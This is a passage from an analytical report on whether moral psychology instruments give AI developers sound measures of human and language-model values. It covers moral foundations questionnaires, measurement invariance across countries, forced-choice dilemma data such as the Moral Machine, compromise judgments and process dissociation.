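A company that suspects reflection changes the answers to its own questions can test this cheaply by randomly assigning raters to answer immediately or after a delay. With 1,000 raters, about the number that Hitzig and colleagues recruited for CoVal, it could detect a *d* of about 0.18. It should analyze each type of question separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average. If the delayed answers differed, the company would still need a further reason to call them better.

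The evidence does not support treating reflective answers as a different or better training signal than intuitive ones. Brief reflection has little or no consistent effect on moral judgments, and the case for trusting cost-benefit responses more depends on disputed claims about how people reach them.

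## Whether moral foundations give a sound list of values

In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tested how closely six language models match the values of Norwegians by giving them a questionnaire that 1,282 Norwegian adults had already answered. The answers produce five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Andersen and Dichas treated these scores as a model's moral profile, measured its distance from the Norwegian average and tried to reduce it.

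Their procedure assumes that human values fall into five or six universal dimensions, and that a given score means the same thing for every respondent, including a language model. Test authors make a similar assumption when they sort cases by moral foundations, as in nine of the tests that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed.

### The theory and the questionnaire

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why moral codes around the world have much in common yet differ sharply. In their view, people evolved to react quickly to a few kinds of event, such as a child in pain or a traitor in the group, and each culture builds its own morality on those reactions. The foundations include care (concern about suffering), fairness (concern about cheating and unequal treatment), loyalty (attachment to one's group), authority (respect for rank and tradition), and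 purity (the wish to avoid contamination of the body or soul).

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) lists five criteria for calling a moral concern a foundation. People should often use the concern when they judge others, react to it automatically and emotionally, and show it in most cultures. There should also be evidence that it is partly innate, and a solid account of how it evolved. Questionnaires can't establish the last two, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) cites research that found no sign that people inherit their scores. To score a system, a designer doesn't need to settle whether the concerns are innate, but does need to know whether they are separate from one another and whether the scores are comparable.

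Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, for example whether someone was cruel. In the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement such as "I am proud of my country's history". Researchers often call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" foundations, because they hold groups together.

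### What factor analysis can show

If care is a real dimension, people who agree strongly with one care item should tend to agree with the other five. Factor analysis is a way of looking for hidden variables, called factors, that would explain such patterns. It treats an answer as

*xᵢⱼ* = τⱼ + λⱼ*fᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *xᵢⱼ* is person *i*'s answer to item *j*, *fᵢ* is that person's level of the underlying concern, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else that affected the answer. The loading λⱼ describes how strongly the answer depends on the concern. The intercept τⱼ is the answer we would expect from someone at the zero point of the concern, which researchers usually set at the average of a reference group.

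Researchers can state in advance which items belong to which factor, then check how well this model reproduces the correlations in their data. They often use the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated. The CFI normally runs from 0 to 1, and the usual threshold for good fit is 0.95.

Graham and colleagues found that five factors fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.82. In the later studies of the full questionnaire that Zakharin and Bates list, five-factor models scored at most 0.85 and sometimes below 0.70. Some researchers think the index is too harsh here because it is low whenever items are weakly correlated, even if the model is good.

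The answers in the Norwegian data separate two broad groups of concerns much more clearly than five. This is a problem for a five-part list, and it doesn't depend on any fit index. Care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61, although both are noisy, with reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.64. Correcting for this noise raises the estimated correlation to 0.97. The corrected figure is 0.96 for loyalty and authority, but only about 0.28 for care and authority. These corrected correlations are probably somewhat too high, because this kind of reliability estimate tends to run low, but the contrast between them remains.

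### When scores from two countries are comparable

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which researchers usually test in three steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. Configural invariance means that the same items group together in every country.
2. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so that each item reflects the concern equally strongly everywhere. Researchers can then compare associations, such as the link between purity and religion.
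3. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, so that people with the same level of concern give the same answers on average wherever they live. Only then can researchers safely compare countries' average scores.

A small example shows why the intercepts matter. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, and their answers should average 3 on a five-point scale. In one country, the translator rendered "chastity" with a word that people use mainly as praise, and made a similar choice in another of the six purity items. If each choice adds 0.6 points to its item's average score, that country's overall average rises to 3.2. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the countries now differ by a *d* of 0.25, entirely because of the translation.

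### Why studies disagree about the number

The most discouraging result for the original theory came when 8,055 students in 27 countries answered a 20-item version of the MFQ. In each of the nine countries that the researchers analysed first, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation between two foundations above 1. A correlation cannot exceed 1, and such a result usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support. When the researchers let the items regroup, only ten of the 20 belonged most strongly to the foundation they were written for. The regrouped model could be estimated in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. The researchers never got as far as comparing average scores.

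Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 30 societies. Five factors appeared in both Western and non-Western samples, although the loadings differed. This supports configural invariance but not metric invariance, so even this result does not justify ranking countries by their scores.

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different questions. Doğruyol and colleagues used data from Many Labs 2, the project by Klein and colleagues, whose participants answered only the 15 relevance questions. With this single format, the CFI was 0.94. The full MFQ mixes relevance ratings with agreement ratings, and people who give high numbers in one format don't necessarily do so in the other. A five-factor model can't represent this effect of format, so it fits the full MFQ badly even if the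 foundations are real.

In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation with 464,229 people in five samples. Adding factors for the two question formats greatly improved the model's fit and changed the correlations between the foundations and people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. Some published links between foundations and attitudes therefore depend partly on how researchers handled the question formats.

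The studies also grouped countries differently. Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs, while the 27-country team fitted its first model in each country separately, with samples of 139 to 411 people. Fitting each country separately is more demanding, and a complicated model is more likely to fail with small samples. But pooling countries can hide differences within a bloc.

When Zakharin and Bates took the formats into account, the number of foundations rose from five to seven. They built their model on answers from 2,271 people, then replicated it in four further samples totalling 9,225 people, including some in the United States, Australia and China. Care and fairness did not change. Loyalty split into loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country, purity split into purity and sanctity, and authority narrowed to respect for hierarchy. The model also has a general factor for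 the tendency to score high on all of them.

Researchers built this model by looking at the data, so it needed this kind of replication, and the replication succeeded. But the model's finer distinctions don't hold everywhere. In a Swedish sample of 2,282 adults, the two kinds of loyalty were too highly correlated in some groups to separate.

Factor analysis can only sort the questions in the questionnaire. When British researchers added nine items about liberty to the MFQ, they found three factors, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty. They could not have found a liberty factor in the original 30 items. The number of foundations therefore depends partly on human psychology, but also on which items the questionnaire includes and how finely researchers want to divide them.

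### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues replaced the MFQ with the MFQ-2. They dropped the relevance format, wrote 116 statements and kept the 36 that worked best. Their studies covered 25 populations, and the main test involved 3,902 people in 19 nations. The largest change was to split fairness into equality (people should receive the same) and proportionality (people should receive what they have earned).

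The table gives a statement for each of the six foundations and the share of intercepts that differed between nations. Atari and colleagues treat up to 25% as acceptable.

| Foundation | Sample statement | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." | 5.3% |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | 21.9% |
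| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." | 24.6% |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | 16.7% |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | 39.5% |

There is good evidence for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. The two had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People on the left were also more concerned about equality, and people on the right about proportionality. With only one fairness score for a chatbot, a developer couldn't tell whether it would share a bonus equally or according to the work each person did.

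The evidence for exactly six factors is weaker than it looks. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.98 in a model that let every item reflect all six foundations to some degree, but it fell to 0.90 when Atari and colleagues tied each item to its own foundation. Several items load more strongly on another foundation than on their own. For example, the statement that a sports team's strength comes from its members' loyalty has a loading of 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority.

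Purity is the hardest foundation to compare across countries. Most of the unusual intercepts came from Argentina and Chile, which also had two of the lowest average purity scores. Those low scores may reflect how Argentines and Chileans understood the questions, so they are poor evidence that people there care less about purity.

The intercept test can also miss a difference in how people use the scale. In the MFQ-2, agreeing with a statement always raises the score. If people in one country choose higher numbers for everything, all the intercepts shift together, and the analysis will treat the shift as a real difference in values. Egypt had the highest average of the 19 nations on five foundations and the second highest on authority. Japan had the lowest on every foundation except purity. Japan's low scores may reflect a reluctance to choose the top of the scale, which is a simpler explanation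 than Japanese people being less concerned than all the others about suffering, inequality, merit, loyalty and authority.

Independent teams have since tested the MFQ-2 elsewhere. Among 1,099 adults in Türkiye, the permissive six-factor model fitted very well (CFI 0.99), though five items again loaded more strongly on a foundation other than their own. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reports that six factors also fitted well among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana (CFI 0.98), even with each item tied to its own foundation. But the purity items had poor internal consistency (reliability 0.58).

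The evidence for replacing the six dimensions with two broad groups, individualizing and binding, is mixed. The Norwegian answers support the division, but the Ghanaian ones don't, because the two groups correlated at 0.97. A single overall factor fitted the Turkish data about as well as two. When Atari and colleagues looked for clusters among the six scores, they found more than one only in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality separated from the rest, which resembles the division between individualizing and binding. In Peru, equality clustered with purity.

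### How well the scores track politics

Moral foundations theory owes much of its fame to American politics. In a 2009 study of 1,548 participants, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that people on the left considered care and fairness more relevant to moral judgment than people on the right did, and that people on the right put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with nearly 7,000 participants.

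| Foundations | Leaning | Original *d* | Replication *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority, purity | Higher on the right | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Care, fairness | Higher on the left | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.22 to 0.32 |

Both differences are real but much smaller than Graham and colleagues first reported. The correlations with political position are 0.14 and 0.13, so politics accounts for about 2% of the variation in the scores. A chatbot that guessed a user's moral priorities from their party would be wrong very often. It would do even worse with Black users, because a meta-analysis that Zakharin and Bates cite found correlations close to zero in Black samples.

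The wording of the MFQ may create part of the political gap. When it mentions authorities, people tend to think of the police or the army rather than an environmental regulator. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested whether conservatives and liberals hold different values or mainly favour their own side. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 542 Americans answered either the original MFQ or one of three modified versions, each about a single group (liberals, conservatives or middle-class people). In the version about liberals, for example, a statement about justice became a statement about justice for liberals.

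Liberals' lead on fairness depended heavily on which group the items were about. When the items were about liberals, the most liberal participants scored about 1.4 points higher than the most conservative on the six-point scale, based on the fitted line. The gap was about 0.6 with the original items. When the items were about conservatives, it was about 0.2 and no longer statistically significant. Liberals' small lead on care did not depend on the group.

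Across both experiments, with 958 participants in total, Voelkel and Brandt found that liberals and conservatives endorsed the foundations more strongly when the people affected were on their own side. But conservatives still scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity when the items named a politically moderate group, so both explanations have some support. A question about "respect for authority" therefore partly measures what people think of the authorities they have in mind. Developers should name several authorities in a test, from a police chief to a union leader, and check whether the answers change.

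It is also unclear whether moral foundations shape political attitudes or the other way round. Other studies that Zakharin and Bates review found that a person's foundation scores are unstable over time and seem to follow political attitudes instead of causing them. If so, a system would be wrong to treat the scores as the underlying cause of a user's opinions.

The political gap inspired a persuasion technique called moral framing, in which the speaker presents a cause in terms of the audience's foundations. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that American conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading text that described pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity. An attempt to replicate moral framing for environmental appeals failed in 2026. The theory could be right about what conservatives value even if the technique doesn't work,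 since a short message may be too weak to change anyone's mind. But a developer has no good reason to make a chatbot tailor its arguments to a user's supposed foundations.

### Behaviour and two rival lists

The Turkish study also tested whether scores predict what people do with money. Participants played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot that the experimenters double and share equally. They also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give to another. The researchers compared the MFQ-2 with a questionnaire based on a rival theory, Oliver Curry's morality as cooperation.

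Curry argues that morality consists of solutions to the problems people face when they live and work together. His list has seven items: helping family, loyalty to the group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. He leaves out purity because it doesn't obviously help people cooperate, and care because he thinks family values and group loyalty already cover it.

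The total score on Curry's questionnaire correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the common pot and 0.15 with gifts in the dictator game. The total MFQ-2 score correlated at 0.06 with contributions, and no single foundation reached 0.1 in either game. The MFQ-2 explained more of the variation in other measures, such as religiosity, political position and discomfort with uncertainty, with an average of 12% against 5% for Curry's questionnaire. Each questionnaire fitted the theory behind it well.

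Neither list predicts behaviour well. Even the correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in what people contributed. The stakes may have been too low to reveal much, since the researchers paid out the game results for only two randomly chosen participants and their partners. The game also measured cooperation, which gives a theory of cooperation an advantage. A study of who keeps religious food rules might well favour the list that includes purity.

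Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is older and broader than either. Its original ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They are goals that guide people's lives, and some, such as hedonism and power, are hardly moral. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, tend to go together and opposite values, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict.

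Tests of Schwartz's list have had the same problems. In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz analysed a short version of his questionnaire in 20 countries of the European Social Survey. They could separate only seven of the ten values, because some adjacent values were too similar. The loadings were comparable across countries, but the intercepts generally weren't, so researchers could compare what the values were associated with in different countries, but usually not how strongly people there held them.

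Schwartz answers the question of how many values there are better than moral foundations theory does. He regards his circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide as finely as they need, and he later divided it into 19. If moral concerns are also continuous, asking whether there are really five, six or seven may be a mistake. A designer would then choose the level of detail that suits the system. For example, a medical chatbot may need to distinguish several kinds of care but have little use for loyalty to one's country.

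### Questionnaires given to language models

Even a questionnaire that works well for people might not work on a language model. Andersen and Dichas included two control questions with obvious answers, to catch respondents who weren't paying attention. Three of their six models failed this check, including both that specialise in Norwegian. The failing models gave much the same answer to every question, often near the middle of the scale, so their average scores could resemble people's even though their answers didn't depend on the questions.

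For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured the distance from the Norwegian average as

*d*² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)

where **x** contains the model's five scores, **μ** contains the Norwegian averages, and Σ records how much the scores vary and how they correlate among Norwegians. (This *d*² is unrelated to the effect size *d*.) A deviation counts for more if few Norwegians deviate in that direction. With five scores, the average *d*² of the Norwegians themselves is 5, which makes a convenient benchmark.

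Two models passed the attention check with the answer scale numbered in either direction. When the lowest rating was numbered 1, Google's Gemma 4 was at a distance of 5.42 from the Norwegian national average, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was at 8.98. When the numbering was reversed, the distances fell to 2.80 and 4.42. Both models were therefore further from the average than a typical Norwegian under the first numbering, but closer under the second. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which result was more accurate, so they reported the midpoint.

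They then told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian survey respondent, without mentioning any foundation. The three models that had passed under the usual numbering moved 44% to 77% closer to the average. Gemma's midpoint distance fell from 3.65 to 2.05, which makes it more typical than most Norwegians. The average is a strange target for alignment, since few people hold the average view on all five foundations, and a model that does may suit hardly anyone.

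If a short instruction can change a model's profile this much, the profile isn't a fixed property of the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same effect with other characters. One persona raised the models' average scores for authority and purity, and another lowered their average scores for most of the foundations.

A developer needs to know whether the scores predict conduct. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the MFQ and two questionnaires about sexism and racism, then gave them ordinary tasks. For the MFQ, the models advised people on real-life dilemmas, such as whether to tell a manager about a colleague's poor work. Another model judged which values the advice supported.

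The questionnaire scores looked sensible on their own. Small changes in wording made little difference, and models that scored high on authority also tended to score high on a patronising form of sexism, as people do. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many answers, and the scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its reference letters for women with praise for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about a sensitive topic triggers a model's safety training, while a routine writing task doesn't.

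A correlation across so few models is imprecise, and each questionnaire had only one matching task, so a better task might reveal a closer link. Still, anyone who wants to use the scores to measure a model's values needs to show that link, which Jung and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

Researchers also can't easily check whether a model's answers have the same structure as human ones. Factor analysis relies on differences between many people, which a single model doesn't supply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one attempt, which used a personality questionnaire. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and the usual human factors didn't appear, although the answers to related items seemed consistent.

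Comparisons between models have produced mixed results. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short stories about moral violations, which a representative sample of Americans had already judged. For every company tested, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries and concluded that they flatten cultural differences, with no consistent benefit from size. The evidence for flattening is stronger for some models than for others. Mistral 7B's answers for the different countries were statistically indistinguishable on 34 of the 36 items, but Qwen 2.5 7B's were indistinguishable on only two. A model can also give different answers for different countries and still represent them inaccurately, and the human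 scores that Münker compared the models with include the purity averages that Atari and colleagues warn against comparing.

### What a designer can use

People have several distinct moral concerns, and a list of only harm and fairness would leave out much of what they care about. Equality and proportionality are separate concerns, and treating them as one hides a common disagreement. Respect for authority is distinct from compassion in most populations studied, even where the two are correlated. Purity matters to many people, but what they count as impure varies so much that a single purity score is hard to interpret.

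The foundations are most useful as a checklist. Someone writing test cases for a chatbot can use them to check that the cases aren't all about physical harm, then add concerns from the rival lists, such as family duties, property and personal liberty. The checklist is useful even if the foundations aren't universal or their number is wrong. If two entries overlap, the only result is a few redundant cases.

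Scoring people or models on the moral foundations is more demanding. A developer who wants to compare the values of two populations should first test whether the questionnaire's item intercepts are equal across them, and should report the answers to individual items alongside any total. To learn how a model treats loyalty or authority, the developer should observe how it responds when a user asks for help with a disloyal act or an unjust order. A questionnaire score also doesn't show how the model would settle a conflict between two concerns, which is the objection Kierans and colleagues raised.

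Moral foundations make a good checklist of things people care about, but the evidence does not support using any fixed set of five, six or seven scores as a universal measure of human values. There is even less support for using such a set to measure a language model's values.

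## What forced choices reveal about a person's values

In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed that machines could settle ethical dilemmas by a kind of vote. Their program learns each person's preferences from choices between two fatal accidents involving a driverless car, then predicts how each person would choose in a new dilemma and counts the predictions as votes. Rachel Freedman and colleagues used people's choices between patients who need a kidney to break ties in an algorithm that matches patients with donors. Both projects assume that a person's choice between two options shows a stable value that a system can learn.

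A common tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which chatbot developers also use to train reward models. For a choice between patients A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

where P(A) is the chance that the person picks A, Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the patients' values on feature *j*, and βⱼ is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to each decade of life gained and −0.5 to each past crime. Patient A would gain two decades and has committed one crime, while patient B would gain one decade and has committed none. The sum is 0.5, so this person should pick A about 62% of the time. The program works backwards from many such picks to the weights.

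The weights will mislead if the person wanted an option that wasn't on the list, chose for a reason the program doesn't account for, would answer differently next week, or would act differently in a real case.

### When equal treatment is an option

Noothigattu and colleagues took their data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which players decide whom a driverless car should kill. Players cannot tell the car to ignore the victims' age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters by asking 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain how cars should be programmed to choose between, for example, men and women. About half the participants had to favour one group, while the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

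When forced to choose, 87.7% of participants would save the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about whether to save more people or fewer, seven of the eight in all.

These results don't contradict each other. A forced choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether they think that preference should count. If nearly everyone is very slightly inclined to save women, nearly everyone will choose the women when the options are otherwise the same. A program based only on those choices could end up treating a slight preference as a firm principle.

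The Moral Machine is less exposed to this mistake than a single question about men and women, because its accidents differ in several ways at once, so a faint preference has little influence when it competes with the number of lives at stake. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the experiment, make a similar point in their reply to the two critics. They argue that a player who thought cars should ignore age could disregard it in every accident, and that if millions had done so, the analysis would have shown no preference for the young. They accept that players had no way to say outright that age shouldn't matter.

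Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the third option. The first two options said whom the car would kill, while the third said only that it would treat lives equally. The same policy would sound much worse if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues note, the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% of participants now preferred to save people who obey the law over people who break it.

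The reply also contains previously unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After 13 decisions, players could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equal treatment for sex, fitness, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car acted or stayed on course. Players still clearly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally.

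The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each one started at the program's estimate of the player's preference, which may have pulled answers towards the earlier forced choices, and only players who volunteered for the extra page saw them. But the pattern was much the same when Awad and colleagues counted only the sliders that players had moved.

Social status was the exception. In the accidents, players tended to save high-status characters over low-status ones, but on the sliders they mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues interpret the choices as showing an implicit bias that players would not want a car to act on. One could also argue that players chose honestly in the accidents and set the sliders to look good. A developer who wants to predict snap decisions should probably use the choices. There is a good case for basing a rule that a machine will apply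 to strangers on what people endorse when asked directly, though this is an ethical judgment about which answers deserve weight. Bigman and Gray make this case with a thought experiment. Forced choices between black and white victims might reveal racial bias, they argue, but that wouldn't mean people want cars to act on it.

### What "equally" means

Treating everyone equally doesn't determine whom an autonomous car should hit. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) distinguishes impartiality, which only rules out considering personal characteristics, from the rule that decides who dies. The car could choose at random, alternate between the two kinds of victim, or stay on course. All three rules are impartial, but their results can differ greatly. Suppose a car will hit a mother and her child unless it swerves,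 and swerving either way kills one of them. Staying on course kills both, and choosing at random among all three paths sometimes does. To avoid a needless death, the car also needs a rule that removes the worst option before it chooses.

The researchers gave 102 people nine dilemmas whose third option spelled out one of the three rules. Participants chose this impartial option 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular version (76%), ahead of random choice (67%) and alternation (61%). Some of that lead may come from a general preference for inaction rather than any feeling about impartiality.

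The wording of the third option made little difference to answers about gender but a large difference to answers about age.

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

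The wording may not explain the whole decline, because the samples differ and the last one is small. But a developer would conclude from the first survey alone that the public wants cars to ignore age, and from the last alone that the public wants them to save the young. Any of the three surveys would have led to the same design for gender.

### Compromises between two moral values

Many real decisions allow a compromise, as when a hospital divides its budget between two groups of patients. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a sacrificial dilemma with intermediate options. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs civilians, B will surrender sooner, and every four civilians killed will save about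 six soldiers. Killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers. Participants could choose to kill no civilians, 4 million, or some number in between.

The 1,745 participants each judged 21 scenarios twice, with different numbers of lives at stake. In one version, neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war. In the other, either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise at least once. These choices were rarely accidental, since 85% of those who compromised in a given version did so at least three times.

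The researchers summarised the average answers with a formula for how right each solution seems. With their estimates, it is close to

*v* = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*)

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved (both in millions), and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on civilians. When nobody had wanted the war, α was 0.61. In the scenario above, sparing all the civilians then scores 1.56, and saving all the soldiers scores 1.53. The best solution spares about 2.0 million civilians and saves 2.9 million soldiers, for a score of 2.19.

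An average judge who followed this formula and had to pick one of the extremes would refuse to bomb, and a program might record a rule against killing civilians. But if the same judge could choose from the whole range of options, they would approve a plan that kills 2 million civilians. The forced answer would therefore be a very poor guide to what the judge thinks is right, even though it accurately records the choice.

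The weights also changed sensibly with the story. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, and the best solution spared about 2.9 million civilians and saved 1.6 million soldiers. A program that learned a single fixed value for a civilian's life would not capture this change.

### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues also presented the compromises as evidence against Greene's dual-process account. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested in 2012 that the emotion behind rule-based responses works like an alarm that people can obey or override but can't weigh against other values. They called this speculative and asked for a test. If they were right, people would choose one extreme or the other and compromise only occasionally, by mistake.

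The researchers checked whether the compromises were consistent. They counted a contradiction when a person's choice in one scenario implied that solution X was more right than solution Y, and their choice in another implied the reverse. Across the 21 scenarios, a person could produce up to 152 contradictions, and random answers produced a median of 61. In the version where nobody had wanted the war, 59% of the people who compromised produced no contradictions.

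Greene replied in a 2023 letter that his theory does not rule out compromise judgments. He cited his earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional responses with assessments of consequences. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) say this misses their main point, which is that even if the theory allows compromises, it contains no mechanism that would make a long series of them consistent with one another. They also object that the work he cited tested only extreme options.

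The researchers are right that such consistency is hard to explain as an accident, but it doesn't establish the unconscious system for weighing values that they propose. Someone who always split the difference would also look largely consistent, because the halfway point is what a person would choose to maximise the number of civilians saved multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. Participants did save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, so splitting the difference can't be the full explanation, though it could account for some of the people who compromised.

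A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute. Either way, most people will accept a compromise in at least some conflicts between moral values, and a test with only two extreme options can't detect that willingness. Adding intermediate options can also mislead, because some people choose the middle of any scale when they are unsure. Varying the range of options would show whether a person keeps choosing the same trade-off or just picks the middle option.

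### What researchers assume when they label a choice

Even when the options suit the person, someone has to interpret the choice. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that anyone who infers a person's reasoning from the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" relies on three assumptions:

1. **Exclusivity:** people use only these two kinds of reasoning. Nobody guesses, or asks what a decent person would do.
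2. **Prescription:** each kind of reasoning always recommends the same answer. Weighing consequences always favours the sacrifice, and following moral rules always forbids it.
3. **Infallibility:** nobody makes a mistake in reasoning or in giving the answer.

Suppose half the people in an experiment accept the sacrifice. If all three assumptions hold, half weighed the consequences and half followed a rule. But the percentages could be the same if any one assumption failed. Without exclusivity, everybody might have guessed. Without infallibility, everybody might have tried to weigh the consequences, and half might have made a mistake. Without prescription, both kinds of reasoning could lead to the same answer, so a person's answer wouldn't show which kind they used.

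One reply is that the labels were meant to describe only people's answers, not their reasons. Rehren reports that Greene defines a deontological judgment as one naturally justified in terms of rights and duties, whatever produced it. On that definition, the criticism applies only when someone uses the labels to infer how people reason, as Greene did in his brain-scanning studies, or as a developer would do by recording a refusal as respect for rules.

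### Process dissociation

Someone might refuse to sacrifice one person for five because they are strongly attached to rules or because they are indifferent to the five, and an ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't separate the two. To distinguish them, Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. The method adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so both deontological and utilitarian inclinations should lead people to reject it.

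The method assumes that a concern for consequences decides a person's answer with probability *U*. When it doesn't, a rule against harm decides with probability *D*. When neither decides, the person accepts the harm. The rates of rejection should then be

*R*(worse) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

*R*(better) = (1 − *U*)*D*

where *R*(worse) is how often the person rejects harm that would do more harm than good, and *R*(better) is how often they reject harm that would do more good. Rearranging gives

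*U* = *R*(worse) − *R*(better)

*D* = *R*(better) / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts that would make things worse and 60% of those that would make things better has a *U* of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and a *D* of 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. Another person might reject 60% of each. Ordinary dilemmas, which measure only *R*(better), would give these two people the same score. Process dissociation gives the second person a *U* of 0, because the consequences made no difference to their answers, and a *D* of 0.60.

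Scoring *D* and *U* separately can be useful. In one experiment in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, people accepted the sacrifice more readily when the victim was guilty of something. *D* was lower by more than 0.8 standard deviations, while *U* did not differ significantly. An ordinary score would have made people look more utilitarian. Conway and Gawronski reported that raising empathy increased only *D* and that mental load reduced only *U*, though the meta-analysis described earlier makes the effect of load look doubtful.

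The estimates are rough for individuals. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* (2025) used ten dilemmas of each kind, a typical number. If the answers are independent, a *U* of 0.30 from twenty dilemmas has a margin of error of about 0.36. A developer could use such scores to compare large groups, but not to decide whether a particular user cares about consequences.

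### Mistakes that look like principles

Process dissociation allows a person to have both inclinations, but Quinlan and Cohen argue that it keeps all three assumptions in some form. The infallibility assumption can seriously distort the results. Someone who cares only about consequences but gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time would reject 90% of the acts that make things worse and 10% of those that make things better. *U* would be 0.80, which is reasonable, but *D* would be 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, so a person with no attachment to rules would appear to have a moderate one.

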